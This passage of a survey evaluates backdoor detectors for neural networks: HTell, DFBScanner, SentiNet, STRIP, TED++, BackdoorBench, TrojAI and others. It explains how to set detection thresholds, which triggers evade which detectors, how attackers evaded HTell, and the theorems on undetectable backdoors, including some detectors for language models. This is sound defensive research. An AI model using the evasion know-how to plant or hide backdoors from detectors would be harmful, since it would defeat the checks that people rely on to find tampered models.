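Recent methods try to reduce the access, clean images or time a defender needs. *DeBackdoor* (2025) is for a defender who can only submit inputs to a single network and has little clean data. It can't compute gradients without access to the weights, so it searches for a trigger by simulated annealing. This method changes a candidate trigger at random and keeps improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum, less often as the search continues. Like Neural Cleanse, *DeBackdoor* produces a trigger the defender can inspect, along with the target label and an estimate of the attack success rate. It outperformed detectors with more access in tests covering eight attacks, five architectures and five datasets.

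*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2025) needs no clean images. For every label, it directly constructs two sets of artificial activations, one meant to resemble those of a normal network and the other to exaggerate the effects of a backdoor. It then measures how strongly each set dominates the network's output and compares the results with those from known clean networks. Zhang and colleagues designed this measure to be hard to manipulate, because attackers had learned to get around simpler measures of the distance between triggered and clean activations.

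The fastest methods detect a backdoor without searching for its trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduce HTell in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. HTell examines only the head, the last part of the network, which turns activations into class scores. They expect a backdoor to enlarge the region of activations that the head assigns to the target label, so random activations should land there more often than in other labels' regions.

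HTell feeds a batch of random numbers into the head and averages the probability each class receives. Suppose a clean network with five classes gives averages of 0.22, 0.18, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20, and a backdoored one gives 0.08, 0.10, 0.62, 0.11 and 0.09. With a threshold of 0.40, HTell labels the first network clean and reports the third class of the second as the target label.

The random numbers have to resemble the activations the head normally receives. If the layer before it produces no negative values, HTell draws them evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it usually draws them from a bell curve around zero. On EfficientNet, a common convolutional network, HTell caught 96.8% of backdoored networks with the bell curve and 62.5% with the even draw.

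HTell correctly flagged 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking 12.69 milliseconds per network. Yu, Yin and colleagues also give results for older methods on a smaller benchmark. The table shows true positive rates followed by false positive rates, all calculated over networks.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BARBIE | HTell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
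| Handwritten digits | 100% / 0% | 75.0% / 0% | 95.0% / 15.0% | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% / 18.2% | 27.6% / 11.7% | 86.2% / 62.3% | 98.1% / 3.9% |
| German traffic signs | 54.2% / 12.8% | 38.9% / 12.1% | 86.7% / 61.5% | 99.1% / 1.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.1% / 15.9% | 69.3% / 15.9% | 92.1% / 68.2% | 99.3% / 0% |

The low rates for Neural Cleanse come mostly from triggers it was not designed to find. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that it did well on ordinary patches and failed on more complex attacks. This does not explain FeatureRE's low rates, since its designers built it for complex triggers and reported 93% accuracy. BARBIE catches most backdoors but also flags more than half of the clean networks on three of the four datasets. Yu, Yin and colleagues suggest that their clean networks, trained from different random starting points, vary more than BARBIE allows for.

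These comparisons need some caution. The published overall true positive rate for Neural Cleanse, 47.19%, is lower than its rate on any of the four datasets, so it cannot be right. The rates also seem to come from two different sets of networks. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same CIFAR-10 figures for Neural Cleanse on a benchmark with 180 backdoored networks. The true positive rate there, 52.78%, matches 95 out of 180 but no whole number out of the 210 backdoored networks in the HTell benchmark. BARBIE's true positive rate of 86.19% matches 181 out of 210 but no whole number out of 180. The two papers share several authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Public contests in model scanning, where the organisers train the networks, are a better check.

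The second paper's own method, DFBScanner, reads the weights and biases of the final layer without running the network. It calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight and the size of the bias, and flags the network if this profile differs too much from that of clean networks. Yu, Fang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95% on their smaller benchmark, at about one millisecond per network. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, the false positive rate was 4.19%.

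HTell detects localised triggers well. In tests with eight patches of different sizes, colours and positions, its true positive rate was at least 95% and its false positive rate at most 5% for each of ten combinations of architecture and dataset. In another test, it detected all 48 networks with patch backdoors when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and 43 of 48 when 1% was.

Both methods are "data-free" only in the sense that the defender needs no images to test a particular network. To set up HTell, Yu, Yin and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, which they used to choose the threshold and the type of random numbers for each architecture. DFBScanner required 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks. This much preparation is practical for a website that checks thousands of uploaded networks of a few common types, but probably not for someone with one unusual network.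 For that person, Neural Cleanse needs less preparation, even if it takes hours to run.

HTell also reports only a label, not a reconstructed trigger, so the defender cannot inspect the trigger or use it to build a filter. Attackers who prepared the head to evade HTell reduced its true positive rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while losing less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Feeding the random numbers in one block earlier raised the rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, but Yu, Yin and colleagues did not test attackers who had also prepared for this change.

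## Setting the alarm threshold and reading published accuracy figures

Almost every detector described so far gives an input, a label or a network a suspicion score, and a defender has to choose how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A paper can report AUROC without making this choice, because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds.

### Calibrating on clean data

A defender with no triggered inputs can still set the threshold, because the false positive rate depends only on clean ones. The procedure has four steps:

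1. Decide what false positive rate the system can tolerate, given how many inputs it handles and what each alarm costs.
2. Run the detector on clean inputs from the place where it will work, and put the threshold at the score that only this share of them exceeds.
3. Run it on a second set of clean inputs, kept apart from the first, and count the false alarms.
4. Plant backdoors in copies of the network, using triggers that played no part in choosing the detector's settings, and measure the true positive rate at the threshold already chosen.

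*Probe before You Talk* (2025), which introduces a detector for language models, gives an example of setting a threshold from clean data. It set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on about 100 trigger-free prompts, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. On a similar number of held-out prompts, the rate was 5% in two of the four tests and 7% and 8% in the others, while the detector caught at least 99% of triggered prompts. With a sample of that size, chance could easily produce eight false alarms instead of five.

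Both sets of prompts came from the same pool, so this check could not show what happens when real inputs differ from the calibration data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that problem in a detector that inspects whole networks, with a threshold set on clean networks trained with a single recipe. In a later test, two of six clean networks scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, causing false alarms. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every network's weight changes to a size typical of clean networks removed both false alarms and lost no detections. DetectViT had the same problem with images, raising extra false alarms when its thresholds were set on food photographs.

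### How many clean images a low rate needs

Suppose the defender wants a 1% false positive rate and has 100 clean images, as many as SentiNet uses. The defender can set the threshold at the highest of the 100 scores. If later clean images resemble these, the false positive rate will be 1/101 on average, but it will exceed 2% in about one calibration in eight ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$) and 3% in about one in twenty ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). With 1,000 images and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the chance of exceeding 2% falls to about one in 200.

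The held-out check is just as imprecise. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 clean images, and an 8% chance of raising three or more. The table gives the highest true rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a check with no false alarms, which is roughly three divided by the number of images.

| Held-out clean images | False alarms expected at a true rate of 1% | Highest plausible rate after no false alarms |
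| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 3% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.01% |

Chou and colleagues report a lowest false positive rate for SentiNet of 0.3%, on the face network. This rate comes from one false alarm in 400 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 0.01% to about 1.4%.

These figures assume the images are independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one street camera may show only a few dozen different scenes, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent images. For a model-level detector, each clean example is a whole trained network, so the samples are usually tiny. One of the thresholds in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is based on a single held-out clean network, which provides almost no evidence about the false positive rate.

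### Alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose SentiNet screens a million images, which a camera taking ten pictures a second produces in about 28 hours, and 100 of them carry a patch that fools the network. On ImageNet, SentiNet caught 98.5% of successful patches and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean images. At those rates, it would raise about 98 correct alarms and about 48,000 false ones (0.048 × 999,900).

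In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs carries a trigger, and the true and false positive rates are $T$ and $F$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The table repeats the calculation with the 0.3% rate from the face network, leaving the true positive rate at 98.5%.

| | False positive rate 4.8% | False positive rate 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
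| Correct alarms | about 98 | about 98 |
| False alarms | about 48,000 | about 3,000 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Precision if half the images carried a trigger | 95.4% | 99.7% |

Even at the lower rate, someone checking the alarms would look at about 30 clean images for every triggered one. The 0.3% comes from a single false alarm, so the true number of false alarms could plausibly be as high as 14,000. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. To establish that, a defender would need to test about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm.

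The last row of the table shows why the problem seldom appears in papers. Many test sets are half triggered and half clean, as in *ConfGuard* (2025), another detector for language models. This split is reasonable for measuring the two rates, but any precision calculated from it will be far higher than the precision in ordinary use.

Voting over video frames can greatly reduce errors if the errors in different frames are independent. In their film of a banana, Chou and colleagues had a false positive rate of 9.8% per frame and a true positive rate of 93.7%. If errors were independent, a rule that raises an alarm when at least six of ten frames are flagged would give a false alarm on about one in 7,600 clean groups and miss about one in 5,000 patched groups.

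But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. If an odd camera angle makes one frame look suspicious, the next frame probably has the same angle. About 60 of the 610 clean frames raised false alarms. If those 60 had been consecutive, the vote would have raised about six false alarms in 61 groups of ten, the same 9.8% rate. Chou and colleagues report that the vote made no errors, so the false alarms in that film must have been scattered. But 61 groups without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. Voting also delays the decision by ten frames, cannot help with single photographs, and misses a trigger that is visible in only a few of the ten frames.

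### A high AUROC with a useless threshold

Papers often summarise performance at a particular threshold with the F1 score. It combines precision with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of triggered inputs flagged, $FP$ the number of clean inputs flagged and $FN$ the number of triggered inputs missed. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0.

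When Le and colleagues tested IBD-PSC on German traffic signs, the two measures came apart.

| Trigger | AUROC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blend, a faint pattern over the whole image | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Ada-Blend, a version made to be harder to separate | 0.86 | 0.09 |

AUROCs this high mean that the scores separated triggered signs from clean ones well, but the threshold was too high. If half the test inputs carried triggers and there were few false alarms, an F1 of 0.36 means the detector caught about 22% of triggered signs, and an F1 of 0.09 means it caught about 5%. A defender who set the threshold using scores from clean traffic signs, instead of keeping a fixed value, might have caught many more.

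AUROC is also insensitive to performance at low false positive rates, which matters most when triggers are rare. It averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.1% gets only a thousandth of the weight. Two detectors could both score 0.990 even if, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, one catches most triggers and the other catches none. For screening a busy system, the true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate is more useful.

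F1 has a different weakness, since it varies with the proportion of attacked inputs. With SentiNet's patch figures, F1 is 0.97 on a balanced test and 0.004 on the stream of a million images.

### What to check in a published result

A published detection rate depends on which triggered inputs the paper counts. *ConfGuard* and the SentiNet paper both leave out failed attacks. *ConfGuard* counts an input as triggered only if the model's output contains the attacker's full target text. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible because they do little harm, but the resulting detection rate is not comparable with one that covers every triggered input.

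Averages are worth recalculating because they may weight the tests unevenly, as SentiNet's 96.22% does, or be wrong. Le and colleagues report average F1 scores for TED++ of 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on traffic signs, but the individual scores average 0.921 and 0.914. Their averages for the older TED are also too high. TED++ still has the best average on both datasets after correction.

A competing method's reported score depends heavily on who tested it. STRIP's AUROC against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 in the paper that introduced SCALE-UP, 0.931 in the IBD-PSC paper, 0.790 in the TeCo paper and 0.641 in tests by Le and colleagues. All four teams were proposing a rival to STRIP. The networks and exact triggers differed, so the figures may all be correct, but a lead of 0.05 over a competitor means little when the competitor's own score varies by 0.35 between papers.

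Tuning a threshold on the attack makes the result too optimistic. *BlackMirror* (2026), a detector for text-to-image models, uses a threshold that gave a high F1 with few false alarms. Calculating F1 requires triggered examples, which a defender usually lacks. The paper reports a similar trade-off for several kinds of trigger, including patches, so the threshold may well carry over to new ones. Fixing the threshold before using any triggered input would still be a cleaner test.

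Calibration data assumed to be clean may contain triggers. Suppose five of a defender's 300 calibration images carry a trigger and get the five highest scores. If the defender sets the threshold so that three images exceed it, for a 1% false positive rate, the threshold will fall among the triggered images' scores. The detector will then miss, on average, between a third and a half of similar triggered inputs, even though its measured false positive rate will be low.

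The datasets and attacks a paper tested also matter. In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, most tests used simple visible patches and attackers who changed the labels, and only about 20% included the full ImageNet dataset. When they retested selected defences on harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences performed much worse. The emphasis on patches is not a problem for someone worried mainly about stickers, but the small datasets are still a concern because few real cameras produce images of 32 × 32 pixels.

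### BackdoorBench

A test by people with no detector of their own to promote avoids some of these problems. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four network designs, with between 0.1% and 10% of the training data poisoned. That made 11,492 evaluations. They measured the network after each defence had done its work, mainly by clean accuracy and attack success rate, and combined the two in a defence effectiveness rating:

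$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}}) + 1}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by three percentage points scores 0.935.

Most of the defences dealt easily with the plain patch of Gu and colleagues. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did badly on all four datasets, and Wu and colleagues consider them unsuitable for further use. These results may be consistent with the high detection rates in the original papers, because a backdoor can still work when a filter misses only a few poisoned examples. A filter that removes 95% of 2,500 poisoned images leaves 125, and in tests by Hayase and colleagues, 125 poisoned images gave an attack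 success rate of 62.7%.

BackdoorBench provides little direct information about input-level detection because its main scores describe a repaired network, and a detector that only flags inputs leaves the network unchanged. Its software does include SentiNet, STRIP and TeCo, so a defender can run all three against the same attacks.

In one of its side experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a trigger in the top-left corner also responded to it in the top-right corner, but not in either bottom corner. Anyone testing such a detector who moves a sticker to create a "new" trigger should first confirm that the attack still works in the new position.

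### TrojAI

The strictest independent test of model-level detectors was TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity began in 2020. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the test teams trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with triggers. They published some of the networks and held back the rest as a test set and, in most rounds, a separate holdout set. Research teams submitted detectors as software packages, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on machines cut off from the internet. Because a team could resubmit about every 12 hours, it might have fitted its detector to the test set by trial and error. Comparing the detector's test and holdout scores would show whether this had happened.

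A team from Purdue University reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 in four image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021, each with 100 to 288 test networks. The team reconstructed triggers, the approach that Neural Cleanse introduced. Two teams scored 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models, but that round had only 12 test networks. If six of them were clean, a detector that flagged none of the six could still have an underlying false positive rate of up to 39%.

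The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a confident wrong answer. Many early detectors ranked networks fairly well but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting them instead of improving detection. The organisers eventually made AUROC the main measure. The two measures can give very different pictures of the same detector. In one result from August 2020, a detector had an AUROC of 0.71, better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, much worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every network.

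The held-back networks revealed a good deal of overfitting. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the published networks and poorly on the held-back ones. The team's next submission did worse on the published networks but better on the held-back ones, and passed the round. In the submissions they examined, Reese and colleagues did not find test scores much better than holdout scores, so repeated submission seems to have done little harm. Detectors built for one round often failed on the networks of another, although some teams' later versions generalised better. Detectors were also very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, the same weakness that produced the two false alarms on clean networks described above. False positives were "a major issue" throughout, partly because ordinary errors and natural weaknesses in clean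 networks can look like backdoors.

TrojAI came closest to input-level detection in its 2024 mitigation rounds, where a defence could reject suspicious inputs. One entry, PSMA from SRI International, is a separate network that compares an input's activations with those of 300 reference images. Its designers trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images from each. On unseen classifiers, attacks still succeeded 20% of the time against the version that rejects inputs. Its accuracy on classifiers without a backdoor was 91%, compared with 98% for a version that corrects the activations instead, so it probably rejected about 7% of clean images.

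A further experiment tested the correcting version with contaminated reference data. When five of the 300 reference images carried triggers, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% to 25.7%. Clean accuracy did not fall, so a defender checking only that figure would not have noticed the problem.

The programme scored these entries by fidelity, which is the proportion of the attack's success that the defence removes multiplied by the proportion of clean accuracy it keeps. The rejecting version scored 0.79. Losing 7% of clean images lowers fidelity by 7% however rare triggers are, so a good score does not mean the number of false alarms would be tolerable in use.

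For future systems, Reese and colleagues suggest a fast first filter followed by a slower, more accurate check of the inputs it flags. If the second check wrongly confirmed 5% of clean images, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would reduce SentiNet's 48,000 false alarms to 2,400. The reduction would be smaller if the same striking but harmless objects fooled both checks.

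## Which triggers defeat which detectors

A second detector helps only if it catches triggers that the first one misses. Detectors miss different triggers because each relies on the trigger having a particular property. In their 2021 survey, Guo and colleagues observed that each defence targets a specific class of attacks and usually works well only under one threat model. Reese and colleagues list redundant defences among the critical lessons of the TrojAI programme.

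### Nine attacks against five input-level detectors

In October 2025, Le and colleagues compared TED++ with four older detectors. They planted nine backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The table gives AUROC, with the CIFAR-10 figure first and the attack's usual name in brackets.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
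| Small white square (BadNets) | 0.641 / 0.953 | 0.964 / 0.903 | 0.996 / 0.964 | 0.968 / 0.957 | 0.994 / 0.938 |
| Stamp fitted to the network (Trojan) | 0.712 / 0.747 | 0.922 / 0.215 | 0.965 / 0.958 | 0.629 / 0.891 | 0.942 / 0.950 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image (Blend) | 0.739 / 0.915 | 0.688 / 0.622 | 0.995 / 0.912 | 0.992 / 0.932 | 0.921 / 0.996 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 0.456 / 0.456 | 0.725 / 0.301 | 0.974 / 0.886 | 0.965 / 0.914 | 0.917 / 0.914 |
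| Varies with the input (IAD) | 0.987 / 0.998 | 0.966 / 0.897 | 1.000 / 0.963 | 0.815 / 0.938 | 0.999 / 0.976 |
| Source-specific, fixed (TaCT) | 0.460 / 0.425 | 0.600 / 0.497 | 0.834 / 0.488 | 0.686 / 0.844 | 1.000 / 0.917 |
| Source-specific and varying (SSDT) | 0.492 / 0.511 | 0.497 / 0.510 | 0.485 / 0.531 | 0.925 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.958 |
| Patch that blurs the internal separation (Ada-Patch) | 0.821 / 0.993 | 0.796 / 0.890 | 0.886 / 0.971 | 0.864 / 0.943 | 0.996 / 1.000 |
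| Faint pattern that blurs it (Ada-Blend) | 0.910 / 0.939 | 0.755 / 0.598 | 0.859 / 0.864 | 0.623 / 0.740 | 0.931 / 0.969 |
| Average | 0.691 / 0.771 | 0.768 / 0.604 | 0.888 / 0.837 | 0.830 / 0.906 | 0.967 / 0.957 |

No detector scores highest on every attack. IBD-PSC has the highest score on five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, including the plain square, the faint pattern and the warped image. TED++ has the best average because its score never falls below 0.914, while every other detector scores below 0.65 on at least one attack.

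These results come from the TED++ designers' own tests, which gave TED only five clean images per class, far fewer than in TED's original tests. If TED and TED++ faced only 50 triggered and 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, as seems likely, an AUROC near 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so small leads could be due to chance. The other three detectors' scores don't fit a test set of that size, so they probably come from different test images.

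Le and colleagues say that TED++ scored above 0.95 in almost all cases. With five clean images per class, it did so in 11 of the 22 cases in their tables. Four of the 22 are attacks on Tiny ImageNet, and IBD-PSC beat TED++ on three of them. On the plain square trigger, IBD-PSC scored 0.951 and TED++ scored 0.882.

### Plain patches

A plain localised patch satisfies nearly every assumption that detectors make, and four of the five detectors scored above 0.9 against it on both datasets. The fifth, STRIP, scored 0.953 on traffic signs but 0.641 on CIFAR-10. Le and colleagues do not explain the gap. The choice of photographs used for blending may matter, because blending weakens a white square most where the other photograph is also bright. The particular network may also matter.

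SCALE-UP did worse than chance against the fitted stamp on traffic signs. Its score of 0.215 means that it rated a random clean sign as more suspicious than a random triggered one 79% of the time. Brightening the images presumably spoiled the stamp but left the predicted labels of clean signs unchanged. Reversing the score would not help a defender, because on the same dataset SCALE-UP tends to rate signs with the plain square as more suspicious than clean ones.

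A detector can miss even a plain patch for reasons unrelated to the patch's pattern. SentiNet can miss a very large patch, and Neural Cleanse works less well on deep networks and cannot be used on networks with only two classes.

### Everyday objects and natural content

A physical trigger is an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, that somebody wears or places in front of the camera. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven such objects on face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. With a quarter of the training images poisoned, six of the objects succeeded at least 98% of the time on VGG16, a standard network. Earrings succeeded only 69% of the time, because anything off the face had little effect on the network's output.

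They then ran four defences against the six successful objects, using code from each method's designers. The table gives the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse flagged, and the share of poisoned or triggered images that the other three defences flagged.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
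| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of 60 backdoored networks, which covered ten target labels per trigger object. With its threshold set by Wenger and colleagues for a 5% false positive rate, STRIP missed most photographs containing a trigger. Activation clustering did worse than its column in the table suggests, because it also flagged between 58% and 74% of clean images. Deleting the images that spectral signatures flagged and retraining the network lowered attack success by less than two percentage points.

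Wenger and colleagues argue that activation clustering failed because the triggers were real objects. A face-recognition network may already have features for sunglasses or scarves, so a photograph with the trigger activates many of the same units as one without it. The correlation between the two sets of activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.86. STRIP failed because it superimposes another photograph on the input, which leaves a bandana much less distinctive than a block of bright pixels.

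The poison rate makes the results for the two training-set filters hard to generalise. With about 430 clean training photographs of ten people and a 25% poison rate, the target person's class would have had roughly 140 poisoned images and 43 genuine ones. Both filters assume that poison is the minority of its class, but here it was about three quarters. They might do better at a lower rate. This objection does not apply to Neural Cleanse or STRIP, which do not use the training set.

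Sunglasses and bandanas also kept working as triggers under blur, compression and noise that noticeably lowered the network's accuracy on clean faces. This could be a problem for TeCo, which needs some corruptions to disable the trigger and others to leave it working, but Wenger and colleagues did not test it.

A semantic backdoor is triggered by a natural kind of image that the task does not normally include, such as cars with racing stripes, rather than by an added object. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose detectors do not work well here because the triggered images need not share any small pattern that a trigger search could find.

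Berta and colleagues propose comparing whole networks instead. A consumer protection authority orders a network from a training company, then trains fewer than 30 clean and backdoored networks itself from the same data and instructions. It measures the distance from the company's network to each clean one and takes the median. A large median suggests a backdoor. Berta and colleagues report that the method often separated clean and backdoored networks completely. However, it requires knowing the training data and the exact training recipe, which someone who downloads a finished network rarely knows.

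### Faint patterns and warped images

Some triggers cover the whole image with a faint pattern, such as a second photograph at low opacity, which violates the assumption that a trigger is small. For Neural Cleanse, a pattern at 10% opacity over a 32 × 32 image has a size of about 102, roughly the same as a solid 10 × 10 sticker. That is well above the median size in Wang and colleagues' example network, so the trigger would not look small there.

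SentiNet would also struggle to find a single region to cut out. SCALE-UP scored below 0.7 on both datasets, probably in part because the limit on pixel values erases faint differences in bright areas. STRIP's performance again depended on the dataset, scoring 0.739 on CIFAR-10 and 0.915 on traffic signs.

A warping trigger bends the image slightly without adding a pattern. STRIP blends the bent photograph with an ordinary one, which hides the small shifts that the network responds to, and it scored 0.456 on both datasets. Neural Cleanse searches for a single pasted pattern, which cannot reproduce a bend, and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that it can miss both blended and warped triggers.

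Detectors that do not alter the image do much better. IBD-PSC amplifies the network's parameters instead, and TED and TED++ only record activations, so the trigger stays intact. All three scored at least 0.88 against warping triggers on both datasets.

### Triggers that vary with the input or depend on its class

An input-varying trigger gives each image its own pattern. Ma and colleagues found that this defeats SentiNet, because a region cut from one image has no effect when pasted onto another.

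STRIP, by contrast, scored 0.987 and 0.998 on them, its best results on either dataset. It tests only whether an image's label survives blending, without moving the trigger to another image, so a pattern unique to that image can control the label as strongly as a reusable sticker.

Source-specific triggers are much harder for STRIP to detect, because the target label depends on both the pattern and the object it appears on. Suppose a flower makes the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. If blending hides the stop sign, the flower stops working even if it's still visible. The triggered label then changes about as easily as a clean one, and the difference that STRIP measures disappears.

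STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC all score between 0.485 and 0.531 against SSDT, whose trigger is source-specific and varies with the input. On Tiny ImageNet, IBD-PSC falls to 0.335. Amplifying the network does not help if the triggered prediction was never unusually strong.

TED++ scored 0.998 and 0.958, because a source-specific trigger still moves an input from one class to another as the input passes through the layers. TED++ scored only 0.792 on Tiny ImageNet.

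The fixed source-specific trigger, TaCT, gives less consistent results. In Le and colleagues' own table, IBD-PSC detects it on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.834 and an F1 score of 0.88, although they say that IBD-PSC cannot detect it. Their claim holds only for traffic signs, where IBD-PSC scored 0.488. TED scored low on CIFAR-10 partly because it had too few clean images. Its score rose from 0.686 to 0.743 when Le and colleagues gave it 20 per class instead of five.

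### Triggers that blur the internal separation

Some attackers design triggers so that poisoned and genuine examples of the target class produce similar activations inside the network. This removes the latent separability that activation clustering and spectral signatures need. Tan and Shokri showed that an attacker who controls training can suppress this separability more directly.

Qi and colleagues introduced Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend in a study that challenged the assumption that clean and poisoned activations separate. STRIP scored above 0.9 on Ada-Blend on both datasets. It uses only the network's outputs, so overlap between the activations does not affect it. TED scored 0.623 and 0.740, and the distance limit in TED++ raised these scores to 0.931 and 0.969.

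Le and colleagues conclude that Qi and colleagues were not entirely right, because triggered and clean inputs remained visibly separate in most layers. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because activation clustering examines one layer near the end of the network and cannot use separation in other layers. Blurring also made the attack less successful on CIFAR-10, where both triggers worked about 87% of the time, compared with 100% for the plain square.

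### Tests by people with no stake in these detectors

In 2025, Abad and colleagues, who designed none of the methods described so far, tested 15 defences, including Neural Cleanse, SCALE-UP and spectral signatures. The triggers included a plain patch, a faint overlay, warping and Narcissus, which attackers plant without changing any training labels.

Neural Cleanse detected the plain patch across different network designs, as its designers intended, but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. The published account of this test mentions only poisoned networks, so it gives no false positive rate.

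The two filters did badly on CIFAR-100. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded after each defence, averaged over triggers and network designs.

| Share of training data poisoned | SCALE-UP | Spectral signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

More poison makes the attack stronger, which explains some of the rise. The same difficulty as in the face-recognition study also affected spectral signatures. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 genuine training images, so relabelling 1% of the 50,000 images to one target makes poison half of that class, and relabelling 5% makes it more than four fifths. This difficulty does not apply to SCALE-UP, although Abad and colleagues used default settings throughout and think that this probably made several defences look worse than they are.

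They also repeated one experiment ten times, using the plain patch on CIFAR-100 with a 0.5% poisoning rate. For more than half of the defences, the attack success rate that remained after the defence varied a good deal from run to run. Each cell in the nine-attack comparison seems to represent a single network, so the comparison is weak evidence about small differences.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

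The failures so far were observed in experiments, and a better detector might catch the same triggers. Cryptographers have asked whether a backdoor can exist that no practical detector could find.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that any classifier can be given a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access, provided secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard cryptographic assumption. A tester with only that access could not find, in a feasible amount of time, even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

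They also proved a white-box version, in which the tester has the full network and its training data. The proof assumes that certain lattice and graph problems are hard, and it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. No scanner that runs in feasible time, including Neural Cleanse, could reliably detect a backdoor of this kind.

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem does not apply to reusable stickers. With the backdoor they construct, even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. A reusable sticker lacks this property because anyone who photographs it can print another.

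Two papers from 2026 extend the white-box result to deeper networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, require three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random compression of the input.
- The remaining layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

Backdoored and honest networks then have almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart. If the first layer compresses $n$ input values into $m$, the remaining difference is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$.

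This backdoor has no target label. Its owner can change any input a great deal while keeping the network's output nearly the same. Honestly trained networks contain such pairs of inputs too, but without the secret nobody can find them efficiently, assuming that standard lattice problems are hard.

Choudhary and colleagues study convolutional networks and vision transformers of the kind people download. Assuming that the statistical problem sparse PCA is hard, they prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish their backdoored network from a clean copy with random noise in its weights. The proof does not compare the backdoored network with ordinary trained networks, which have no such noise. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a careful buyer might notice the larger losses.

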